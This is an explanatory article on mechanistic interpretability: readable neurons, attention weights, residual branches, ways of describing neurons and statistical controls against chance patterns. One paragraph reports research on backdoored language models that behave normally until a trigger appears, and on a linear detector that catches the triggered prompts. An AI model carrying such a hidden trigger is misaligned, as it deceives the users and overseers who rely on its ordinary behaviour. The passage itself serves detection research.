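# Interpretable neurons, attention weights and residual-branch magnitudes in trained neural networks

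## What are neurons, attention weights and residual branches, and when does one count as interpretable?

An artificial neural network computes its output in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. People design the layout and the training procedure, which then adjusts the weights until the network does well on many examples. Nobody decides what the numbers between the input and the output should stand for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

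Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from those intermediate numbers. Researchers can read three kinds from a running network without training an extra tool: the activation of a single neuron, the weight that one word gives to another in the attention mechanism, and the size of what a layer computes compared with what it passes on unchanged. Some of these numbers have a meaning that people can identify. Around 2015, for instance, researchers who inspected the neurons of text-processing networks by hand found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line.

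### One transformer layer

The transformer is the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, $h$, for each token. A layer changes that vector in two steps:

$$a = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h' = h + a$$

$$m = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h')), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h' + m = h + a + m$$

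Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before the next operation uses it. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately.

Each layer only adds to $h$, so after many layers the vector equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of every attention and MLP part so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The skip path carries $h$ past the attention part unchanged, and then carries $h + a$ past the MLP. A transformer layer also has two computed branches, attention and the MLP, whose outputs $a$ and $m$ are added to the skip path.

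The attention weights sit inside $a$. An attention part consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head derives three vectors from every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For token $i$, the head compares its query with the key of each token $j$ and turns the scores into shares:

$$w_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then multiplies each value vector by its share, adds the results and multiplies the sum by one more matrix. An attention weight $w_{ij}$ is the share that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in one head. In a model that generates text,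 $j$ can only be $i$ itself or an earlier token.

The neurons sit inside the MLP. Writing $x$ for $\mathrm{Norm}(h + a)$ and leaving out constant terms, the MLP computes

$$n = g(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\,n = \sum_u n_u\, w_u$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the vector into a much wider hidden layer, the nonlinear function $g$ acts on each hidden number separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. A neuron is one coordinate $n_u$ of the hidden layer, taken after the nonlinearity. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use the word in just this sense and call the coordinates of any other vector "units" or "dimensions". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the same object by its weights: one vector that determines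 what the neuron responds to, and another, $w_u$ above, that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. (Many current models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two hidden vectors together entry by entry. The neuron is then the product, just before $W_{\text{out}}$.)

A neuron is a coordinate of the MLP's hidden layer, not of its output $m$. The distinction matters because of the nonlinearity $g$. Without it, the output would be $m = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}x$, and we could rotate the hidden layer by a matrix $O$, replacing $W_{\text{in}}$ with $O W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}}O^{-1}$. The hidden values would change but the output wouldn't, so there would be no reason to expect any particular coordinate to have a meaning. Applying $g$ to each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry, because rotating the hidden layer would then change the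 output. The hidden layer therefore has a privileged basis, meaning a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out. To a good approximation, the MLP's output and the residual stream don't have one.

A privileged basis makes readable neurons possible but doesn't guarantee them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that accounts for its choice between singular and plural verbs. They needed about a hundredth as many units when they picked from the hidden activations as when they picked from the coordinates of the MLP output. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference.

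In a convolutional image network, the counterpart of a neuron is a channel, the map of one filter's responses across the whole image. A block of a ResNet, the image architecture that made skip paths standard, computes $x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$, where the skip path carries $x_l$ and the computed branch outputs $f_l(x_l)$.

Many vision papers call the computed branch the "residual branch". *Guidelines for the Regularization of Gammas in Batch Normalization* (2022) uses the term for $f_l(x_l)$, and *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020) contrasts the "residual branch" with the "skip path". In work on language models, however, the "residual stream" is the vector on the skip path, so a reader who moves between the two literatures can easily get a result backwards. The branch ratio is the length of the computed branch's output divided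 by the length of the vector on the skip path. Designers often leave this ratio free to vary; according to *Transforming Rank* (2026), many frontier models add the branch without scaling it down.

### Three standards for calling a unit interpretable

Claims that a neuron "means" something differ a great deal in strength. Three standards, from weak to strong, cover most of them:

- Fit: a short description fits the inputs that excite the unit.
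- Prediction: the description predicts the unit's activity on new inputs, including inputs that leave it quiet.
- Control: changing the unit changes the network's output as the description says it should.

Barez and colleagues give an example of a neuron that would meet all three. It is strongly active whenever the current word is "blue" and stays near zero otherwise, and raising or lowering its activation moves the model's output towards or away from things to do with blue. Most neurons don't meet all three, often because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

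Fit is the easiest standard to check and to satisfy by accident. The usual procedure is to collect the inputs with the highest activations, show them to people, and ask whether the description applies. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall, the share of inputs activating the neuron that the description covers. They imagine a neuron that fires for pets and test it on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" has a perfect recall of 1, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. Its precision, the share of described inputs on which the neuron fires, is only 0.5. "Dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67, and only "pet" scores 1 on both.

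Prediction requires both numbers to be high and the test data to be new. The writer of a description fits its wording to inputs they have already seen, so Oikarinen and colleagues require that the test inputs not overlap with those.

An audit of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, showed that even descriptions that closely fit a neuron's recorded activity can make many errors in predicting when it fires. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to write descriptions for about 300,000 of the model's neurons and to score how well each description matched the neuron's activity. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, drew 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6 percent. For each one, they generated new sentences that the description covered and searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron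 fired. Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. Descriptions assigned to neurons at random did far worse, scoring zero on a measure that combines the two.

They explain how a poor description can get a high score. The score was based on ten text samples, five with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001", half of the description is wrong. But five random samples from a huge corpus will almost never contain "2001", so the error almost never lowers the score.

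### Ablation, steering and the control standard

A unit can reliably track something that the rest of the network never uses. Testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention, and there are two basic kinds.

Ablation means replacing a quantity with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measuring what the network then does worse. For example, one can hold a neuron at its average while the model processes "The parents" and measure how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" shrinks.

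Steering means scaling a quantity or setting it to a chosen value, then checking whether the output changes as the quantity's description predicts. For example, if a neuron is thought to represent "blue", researchers can increase its activation and see whether the model becomes more likely to write about blue things.

The result of an ablation can depend on the replacement value. If a neuron stays near 0.4 on every input, later layers may have adapted to that constant, and setting the neuron to zero does damage unrelated to its meaning. Arora and colleagues warn that zeros can produce activations unlike any in normal operation, and they use averages in their main experiments. A null result doesn't prove that a unit is idle, since other parts of the network may carry the same information. When an ablation does cause damage, the damage may not be specific to the behaviour being studied. Barez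 and colleagues recommend comparing the ablation with that of randomly chosen components of the same size, and measuring the effect on unrelated behaviours too.

Huang and colleagues also tested the GPT-4 descriptions against the control standard. For a neuron described as responding to years, they gave the model sentences like "The year after Y is", which it completes correctly. They then ran the model on one year while copying in the neuron's activation from a run on a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should change to match the year the activation came from. They found no evidence that the neurons played this role. However, a concept spread over many neurons would survive the swap of one, and more recent work partly supports this objection. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct a task that requires getting from a city to its state and then to the state's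 capital. They could change the model's output by steering small sets of neurons, such as the set that maps the city to the state.

Control is the strongest standard in that it supports the most useful conclusions, but a unit that passes it may not pass the others. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained models that rewrite a network's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. A feature's input score measures how well it responds to a concept, and its output score measures how much turning it up promotes the related words. In two Gemma 2 models, high input scores were typical of early layers, while high output scores appeared in later ones. Knowing what activates a unit may therefore tell us little about what the unit does, and vice versa.

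Researchers can misidentify what they steered even when a steering experiment succeeds. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions from NormBank, a dataset about social norms. They built a steering direction (a vector to add to the activations) while the answers were labelled A, B and C, then reassigned the labels. If the direction controlled the model's judgement, its effect should have followed each answer to its new label. The scores moved more with the old label than with the answer's meaning, and the same happened when the labels became X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. Results from the original labelling alone would have suggested that the direction controlled the judgement. The experiment used directions rather than single neurons, but there is no obvious reason why neurons would be exempt.

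The same standards apply to attention weights and residual branches, with small adjustments. The description "this head attends to the previous token" can be tested for fit and prediction, and it can fail. An attention weight already has a literal meaning because the formula defines it as a share. The claim that a large share marks a token that mattered to the output goes further and falls under the control standard. Similarly, we can measure that a layer adds little to what it receives, but concluding that the network can do without the layer is a prediction about an ablation.

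### Searching without a hypothesis, and probing for a concept

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two approaches to interpreting networks, one that "identifies the roles of network components" and one that "identifies network components for given roles".

In a hypothesis-free search, the researcher scores all the units of a network on some general property, inspects those that stand out, and only then tries to describe their roles. Probing starts with a concept, such as whether a word is a noun. The researcher collects labelled examples and trains a small classifier (the probe) to predict the label from the activations. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant.

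High probe accuracy can show that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. If the probe is powerful enough, high accuracy may not even tell us much about what the activations contain, because the probe can learn to compute the answer itself. A common check, due to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the activations.

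For some purposes, it is enough that information is present. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied backdoored models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, a simple linear detector separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99 percent, where 50 is chance), although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The detector works as an alarm, even though it doesn't explain the mechanism.

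A probe can't find a concept that nobody thought to test for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a small transformer that learned modular addition, which wraps around like hours on a clock. It used a method based on Fourier transforms rather than adding and carrying as people would, and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect. A list of plausible concepts drawn up in advance would probably not have included it. Without such a list, a researcher writes the description after looking at the data and picking the most striking units out of thousands, so a good fit on the inputs that prompted the description is very weak evidence that it is right.

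## How are neurons searched for meaning when no one knows what to look for?

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, has 458,752 neurons, too many for anyone to study by hand. A search without a hypothesis therefore needs a procedure that can be applied to every neuron in the same way and that produces results short enough for people to read. Researchers mostly use one of four procedures: they collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, match the neuron to a library of labelled concepts, have language models write and test descriptions of it, or screen neurons by their statistics and weights.

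### Inputs that excite a neuron

The simplest procedure is to rank the inputs in a large dataset by the neuron's activation and look at the top of the list. In a language model, the neuron has one activation per token, so researchers usually rank passages by the highest activation in each and mark the tokens where it occurred. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* provides 32 such passages for every neuron in Llama 3 8B, more than 14 million in total.

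A dataset can only turn up inputs that it contains, and real inputs mix many things together. If the top images all show a dog on grass, the neuron could be responding to the dog or to the grass. The alternative is to build an input from scratch. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace this idea to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan, who looked for the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} a(x)$$

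where $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on image $x$ and $\rho$ fixes the image's length as a vector. Without that limit, making every pixel value larger would often be enough to raise the activation. The search starts from a random image and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel so that the activation rises. It takes a small step in that direction, rescales the image to length $\rho$, and repeats. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, early neurons yielded lines and curves in particular positions, and late neurons yielded whole digits. The method suits text less well, because there is nothing halfway between two words for a small step to land on.

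Both versions describe a neuron by the inputs that produce its extreme activations, but most of its effect comes from other inputs. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each channel of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn and measured how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on every image in a test collection. The 15 images that activated a channel most, which are all that some description methods look at, accounted for 0.26 percent of the channel's total effect on average. The top 100 accounted for 1.5 percent, and the top tenth of all images for 31 percent. Strongly activating images therefore matter more than average ones, but there are too few of them to account for much of a channel's effect.

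A neuron's weaker activations can also correspond to an unrelated concept. Channel 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 activates most strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at the top images would conclude that it detects snow.

### Matching neurons to a library of concepts

Interpreting neurons by looking at pictures still requires a person to examine each neuron. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the step from pictures to labels in *Network Dissection*. They assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people had marked where each concept appears, mostly pixel by pixel. The concepts include 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours.

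The method treats each channel as if it were trying to outline one of these concepts. It runs every image through the network and finds the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions. It then enlarges the channel's map to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold. Calling that region $M_k(x)$ for channel $k$ and image $x$, and the labelled region for concept $c$ $L_c(x)$, the score is the intersection over union:

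$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. If a channel highlights 100 pixels, the concept covers 400, and they share 60, the score is 60/440, or about 0.14. Each channel gets the label of its best-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

That threshold looks very low. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that nobody justified it, and that even the best examples shown reach only about 0.3. The objection has some force, but the method itself is partly responsible for the low scores. Since a channel can highlight only 0.5 percent of positions, one that fires only on a concept covering 5 percent of the pixels can't score above about 0.1. A low score therefore doesn't always mean a poor detector. *Understanding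 the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied a variant of the method to a scene classifier, and one channel matched "airplane" with a score of only 0.09. Yet a simple cut-off on that channel's peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6 percent balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50), on a dataset the classifier hadn't trained on.

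A more serious problem is that someone had to choose the library's concepts in advance, and the method can only test each neuron against that list. A neuron with a clear meaning that isn't on the list gets no label or the nearest one available. A person had described one channel as responding to horizontal lines, but the method labelled it "crosswalk". In the 2017 study, crowdworkers also judged the labels of channels that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the human ones. In the first layer they accepted 82 percent of the human labels but only 37 percent of the automatic ones, because Broden has too few words for simple colours and textures.

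The 2020 study replaced hand-drawn labels with a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects in new images, and raised the number of concepts to 1,825. The search is still limited to listed concepts, and any mistakes by the segmentation model are now counted as the neuron's.

*CoSy* (2024) notes that the original method is also limited to one concept per neuron. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes an extension that searches for logical formulas such as "cat OR dog". The search scores each concept alone and keeps the best few. It then combines each of these with every concept in the library, keeps the best few again, and repeats until the formulas reach a chosen length. Shorter formulas remain candidates, so the best score cannot fall as the maximum length increases. A higher score for a longer formula is therefore weak evidence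 that the neuron combines those concepts.

### Descriptions that a second model can test

Language models made it possible to drop the list. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure behind the GPT-4 descriptions of GPT-2 XL. It uses a subject (the network under study), an explainer and a simulator, and GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator. For each neuron, the procedure runs as follows:

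1. Run the subject on many texts and collect those that excite the neuron most.
2. Show the explainer these texts with the neuron's activations, and ask what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the simulator the description and some other texts, without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the neuron's true activations.

The usual comparison is the correlation coefficient. With true activations $a_t$, predictions $s_t$ and their averages $\bar a$ and $\bar s$,

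$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

Suppose the neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 5 and 1, and the simulator predicts 0, 1, 4 and 0. The averages are 1.5 and 1.25, the numerator is 12.5 and the denominator is about 13.5, so $r$ is about 0.92. The simulator was wrong about the second and fourth tokens, but the score is high because it put the peak on the right token. If it had predicted 0, 0, 4 and 0, the score would have risen to 0.98, even though that prediction also misses the weak activation on the last token. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every prediction would not change the score.

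A stricter comparison checks whether the description preserves what the neuron does to the output. One replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, runs the rest of the network, and measures how far the output moves. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the score as

$$1 - \frac{\text{change in output with simulated activations}}{\text{change in output with the neuron held at its average}}$$

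A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the neuron's average scores 0. Bills and colleagues considered this the better test but mostly used correlation, which takes much less computation.

In a post with the same title as the paper, OpenAI said that the vast majority of these first descriptions scored badly, and that the technique worked less well on larger models. Some of the low scores were due to the models that wrote the descriptions. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) got much higher scores by generating many descriptions per neuron and keeping the best. They worked on Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, whose neurons can be strongly negative as well as positive, and described the two directions separately. For each direction, an explainer based on GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 descriptions. They then scored each description with a simulator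 they had trained for this task, using 20 of the most activating passages and five random ones.

Descriptions of the same neuron can vary widely. The explainer generated several for one neuron from a handful of passages in several languages. They included technical terms (score 0.01), words about stability and quality (0.08), and fragments containing "ab", as in "stab" and "LAB" (0.86). A single attempt would probably have missed the high-scoring description.

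On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert was one of the paper's authors and could revise each description to raise its score. Since the simulator was trained on automatic descriptions, the comparison might have favoured them, so the team repeated it with a larger model that had no such training. Both scores fell, to 0.38 and 0.34, but the automatic descriptions still scored higher. The whole database cost about 21,000 dollars, or less than five cents per neuron.

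These scores still mostly concern top activations, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. They found "bible" neurons that were active on non-biblical text, and said that users who want to steer a model need to know where a neuron is inactive as well as where it fires. Huang and colleagues had found the same weakness in the GPT-4 descriptions. Even an accurate description can fail to explain a neuron's role. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences.

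Related methods let the describing model run its own experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe an agent called MAIA, which looks at a vision neuron's top images, generates or edits new ones, checks the neuron's response and revises its hypothesis. For example, it could remove the dog from a photo of a dog on grass. They also describe SASC, which summarises the short phrases that activate a unit most and then generates new text to fit the summary. Its developers tested it on artificial units with known meanings, and it recovered the right description for 88 percent of them. That fell to about 67 percent when they restricted the source texts or added a lot of noise. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that these figures are too high because the source texts came from the same dataset as the artificial units.

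*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* presents a method that uses existing multimodal models to write free-form descriptions of neurons in image networks, without labelled data or a fixed set of concepts.

### Descriptions with several parts

A single phrase can't describe a neuron that responds to snow at high activations and dogs at low ones. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

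$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in image $x$, and $w_i$ measures how strongly that concept drives the neuron. With a weight of 3 on snow and 1 on dog, the formula predicts an activation of about 3 for a snowy slope and about 1 for a dog indoors. To find the weights, the method first estimates the probabilities, either from human labels or with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. It then fits the neuron's activity over the full range of images while penalising large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. It then adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another no longer helps enough.

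They scored the result on images not used for fitting, with a different SigLIP model as the simulator. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.19 for the best earlier method they tried. These numbers aren't comparable with Choi and colleagues' 0.61, because Oikarinen and Weng scored every test image, not mainly the top ones. A correlation of 0.38 means the description accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in the neuron's activity. When they put the simulated activations back into the network, the score was only 0.07 out of 1, although no earlier method got much above 0.02. Better simulators might help, but Oikarinen and Weng think much of the difficulty is that neurons often have no simple explanation. The method again needs a list of concepts, although it's a long one that includes 6,800 English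 nouns.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each neuron several free-text descriptions. GPT-4o first writes broad hypotheses from the top-activating passages, then splits them into single conditions such as "this neuron activates on the symbol #". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording, and each group becomes one mode of the neuron. For each mode, GPT-4o rewrites the description up to five times, using the scores of earlier versions, and keeps the best.

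The paper reports a gain in correlation of about 0.05 to 0.10 over single-pass descriptions in selected layers of three models. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.51. However, the single-pass baseline is NeuronScope without the rewriting, and it also uses separate modes. The comparison therefore shows that rewriting helps but does not test whether splitting into modes does. The paper also shows its descriptions side by side with those from Choi and colleagues' method, but does not score them.

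It is also unclear how many of the modes are different meanings. NeuronScope found around five per neuron in Llama and a little over two in the other models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. But it clusters the sentences that GPT-4o wrote, and two sentences can differ while describing the same behaviour. For example, Rolla, a town in Missouri, fits all three modes of one Llama neuron: the token "Rolla", towns with notable institutions, and the names of any towns.

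*Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which had crowdworkers compare descriptions of vision neurons, warns that the best method for describing a neuron may depend on the neuron's type.

### Screening by statistics and weights

Describing every neuron is wasteful if most descriptions are bad, so researchers can first screen all the neurons with a single number.

The simplest number is how often the neuron is active. Most specific things, such as legal citations or the word "blue", are rare in ordinary text, so a neuron that detects one should be quiet nearly all the time. A related screen looks for heavy tails, meaning a few activations far larger than the rest. Kurtosis measures this:

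$$K = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{a_t - \bar a}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the neuron's activations. The fourth power lets rare, large values dominate. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A neuron that is at 10 on one token in a hundred and at 0 on the others has a kurtosis of about 98.

Both screens are biased towards neurons that are rarely active. In a collection that is half German and half English, a neuron that was on for all the German text and off for the English would have a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value, even though its meaning would be clear. A neuron that fires on a handful of unrelated tokens can also be rarely active and heavy-tailed without being readable. Liu and colleagues instead studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, so their count of modes may not hold for rarely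 active neurons.

Another screen compares networks that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Researchers have no reason to expect neuron 500 in one network to resemble neuron 500 in the other, so they run both networks on the same text and correlate every neuron in the first with every neuron in the second. A neuron with a close match probably reflects something in the data or the task, since both training runs produced it. Some of the many pairs will match by chance, so the screen needs a baseline. It also misses concepts that one network keeps in a single neuron and the other spreads over several, and it requires a second training run, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

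The last screen uses only weights. A transformer ends by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. Leaving aside the final normalisation, each unit of activation in neuron $u$, which writes along the vector $w_u$, changes the vocabulary scores directly by

$$W_U\, w_u$$

A neuron's direct effect on the output can be written as a list with one number per token. If a few numbers are much larger than the others and belong to related tokens, such as years, the neuron probably promotes that kind of word. Kurtosis can be used to find lists with a few extreme values automatically. This method needs no dataset and shows how the neuron affects the output, which its top-activating inputs don't, but it can't show when the neuron fires. It also leaves out indirect effects. Later layers use the neuron's output too, so a neuron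 in an early layer can have a large effect on the next word even if its own list looks random.

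## How can a real meaning be told from a chance pattern?

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. Suppose researchers test each one for readability, and a meaningless neuron has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. Even if none of the neurons had a meaning, about 307 would pass. Each would look convincing to someone who saw it alone and didn't know how many others had failed.

Brain imaging has had the same problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose signal appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The standard analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs a similar test on BERT, an older text-processing model, with all its weights set at random. It uses 300 sentences from film reviews to check whether the main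 directions of variation in each layer's activations correlate with whether a review is positive or negative. Some directions passed the usual 5 percent threshold, although the network had learned nothing.

### Stricter thresholds and new inputs

A stricter threshold removes most false finds of this kind. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of even one false find by the number of tests. To keep that risk at 5 percent across 307,200 neurons, each neuron has to pass a test that a chance pattern would pass only about once in 6 million times. This would also exclude many neurons with a real but weaker pattern. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient and limits the expected share of false finds among the neurons reported. For example, if 3,000 neurons pass at the one-in-1,000 level, up to about 307 of them, or a tenth, are probably false. That share may be acceptable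 in a list that people will check later.

Another remedy is to repeat the test on new inputs. If 307 neurons passed by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to the second test, we should expect only 0.3 of them to pass again. New inputs can also show that descriptions of neurons are worse than they look. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons from their top activations. It then used only each description to sort 20 new examples by whether they activated the neuron, as half of them did. It sorted 56.5 percent correctly for a small ordinary transformer, where guessing would give 50 percent, and 86.6 percent for a model designed to keep only a few neurons active at a time.

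New inputs usually come from the same dataset as the old ones, though, and some chance patterns are specific to that dataset, so they appear in the new inputs too.

### A meaning that changes with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and novels. They used the 768 numbers in the model's final output for a marker at the start of each sentence. They call these numbers neurons, but the numbers are coordinates of the residual stream, not of an MLP's hidden layer.

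On Quora, the sentences that activated coordinate 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket or a bag. Someone who looked at only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and been confident about what the coordinate represented.

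To find out how common this was, the team annotated sets of ten sentences, with two annotators per set, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for coordinates and in only 14 percent of the sets of random sentences, so the annotators weren't just imagining patterns. But both also found a pattern in 82 percent of the sets for randomly chosen directions. Across the four collections, each coordinate had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

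The explanation is mostly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The ten sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other, and close sentences share a topic. Italy's northernmost villages are mostly German-speaking, but places don't generally become more German-speaking as one goes north. Looking only at top activations can lead to a similar mistake of inferring a trend from the extremes, because they show what lies at the edge of one dataset, not what changes along the direction. Annotators also added some error, as one found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

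Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested the whole range of activations. They sorted each collection's sentences into five equal groups, from lowest to highest activation, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. By chance, this would happen for 1.7 percent of coordinate-word pairs. It happened for 23 to 30 percent of pairs in a single collection, but for only 1.9 percent in all four. Even that is far above chance, because four independent collections would agree by chance on fewer than one pair in a million. Some coordinates do track something general, but the words involved are mostly ones like "is", "can" and "that".

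The result casts serious doubt on the method of reading top activations. It is less informative about MLP neurons, because it concerns the residual stream, which has no strongly privileged basis. A random direction is still an easy control for any search, and if a neuron looks no more readable than a random direction, its readability is not evidence that it is special.

### Running the same search on a random network

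A more demanding control is to apply the whole procedure to a network with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the comparison as a formula. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score on the trained network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ the scores on $B$ random ones. The probability of doing at least this well without any training is then estimated as

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

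With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. That is low enough to test one finding, but not to search every neuron. With the Bonferroni correction, such a search would need more than 6 million random networks. It is more practical to compare how many neurons pass the test in the trained network and in a random one of the same size. If 3,000 pass in the trained network and 2,500 in the random one, most of the 3,000 passes are probably not due to training.

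The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes that predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a trained BERT. The probes easily beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of the network. A random network's activations still carry information about which words are in the text, and words like "awful" are enough to predict a bad review. When probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it was already in the word vectors that went into the network.

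Random weights can also expose a flaw in the scoring. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a version of the weight-based search that scores how well the words promoted by a direction belong together. Most directions from a small model's attention weights scored no better than directions from random matrices, but a minority scored much higher. A new way of producing the word lists raised the scores, but it also raised them for random matrices, so the real improvement was far smaller than the increase in scores.

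In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of each model. In one kind of copy, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used each description to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activated that feature.

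Features from trained and random networks got similar scores in the larger models, but the gap was wider in the smallest ones. In a control, each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, so nothing in the network could identify the word, and scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the descriptions of the random networks' features were correct, but that the features were simple. A feature that fires on one particular word is easy to describe, and an untrained network can produce it as long as its input identifies the word.

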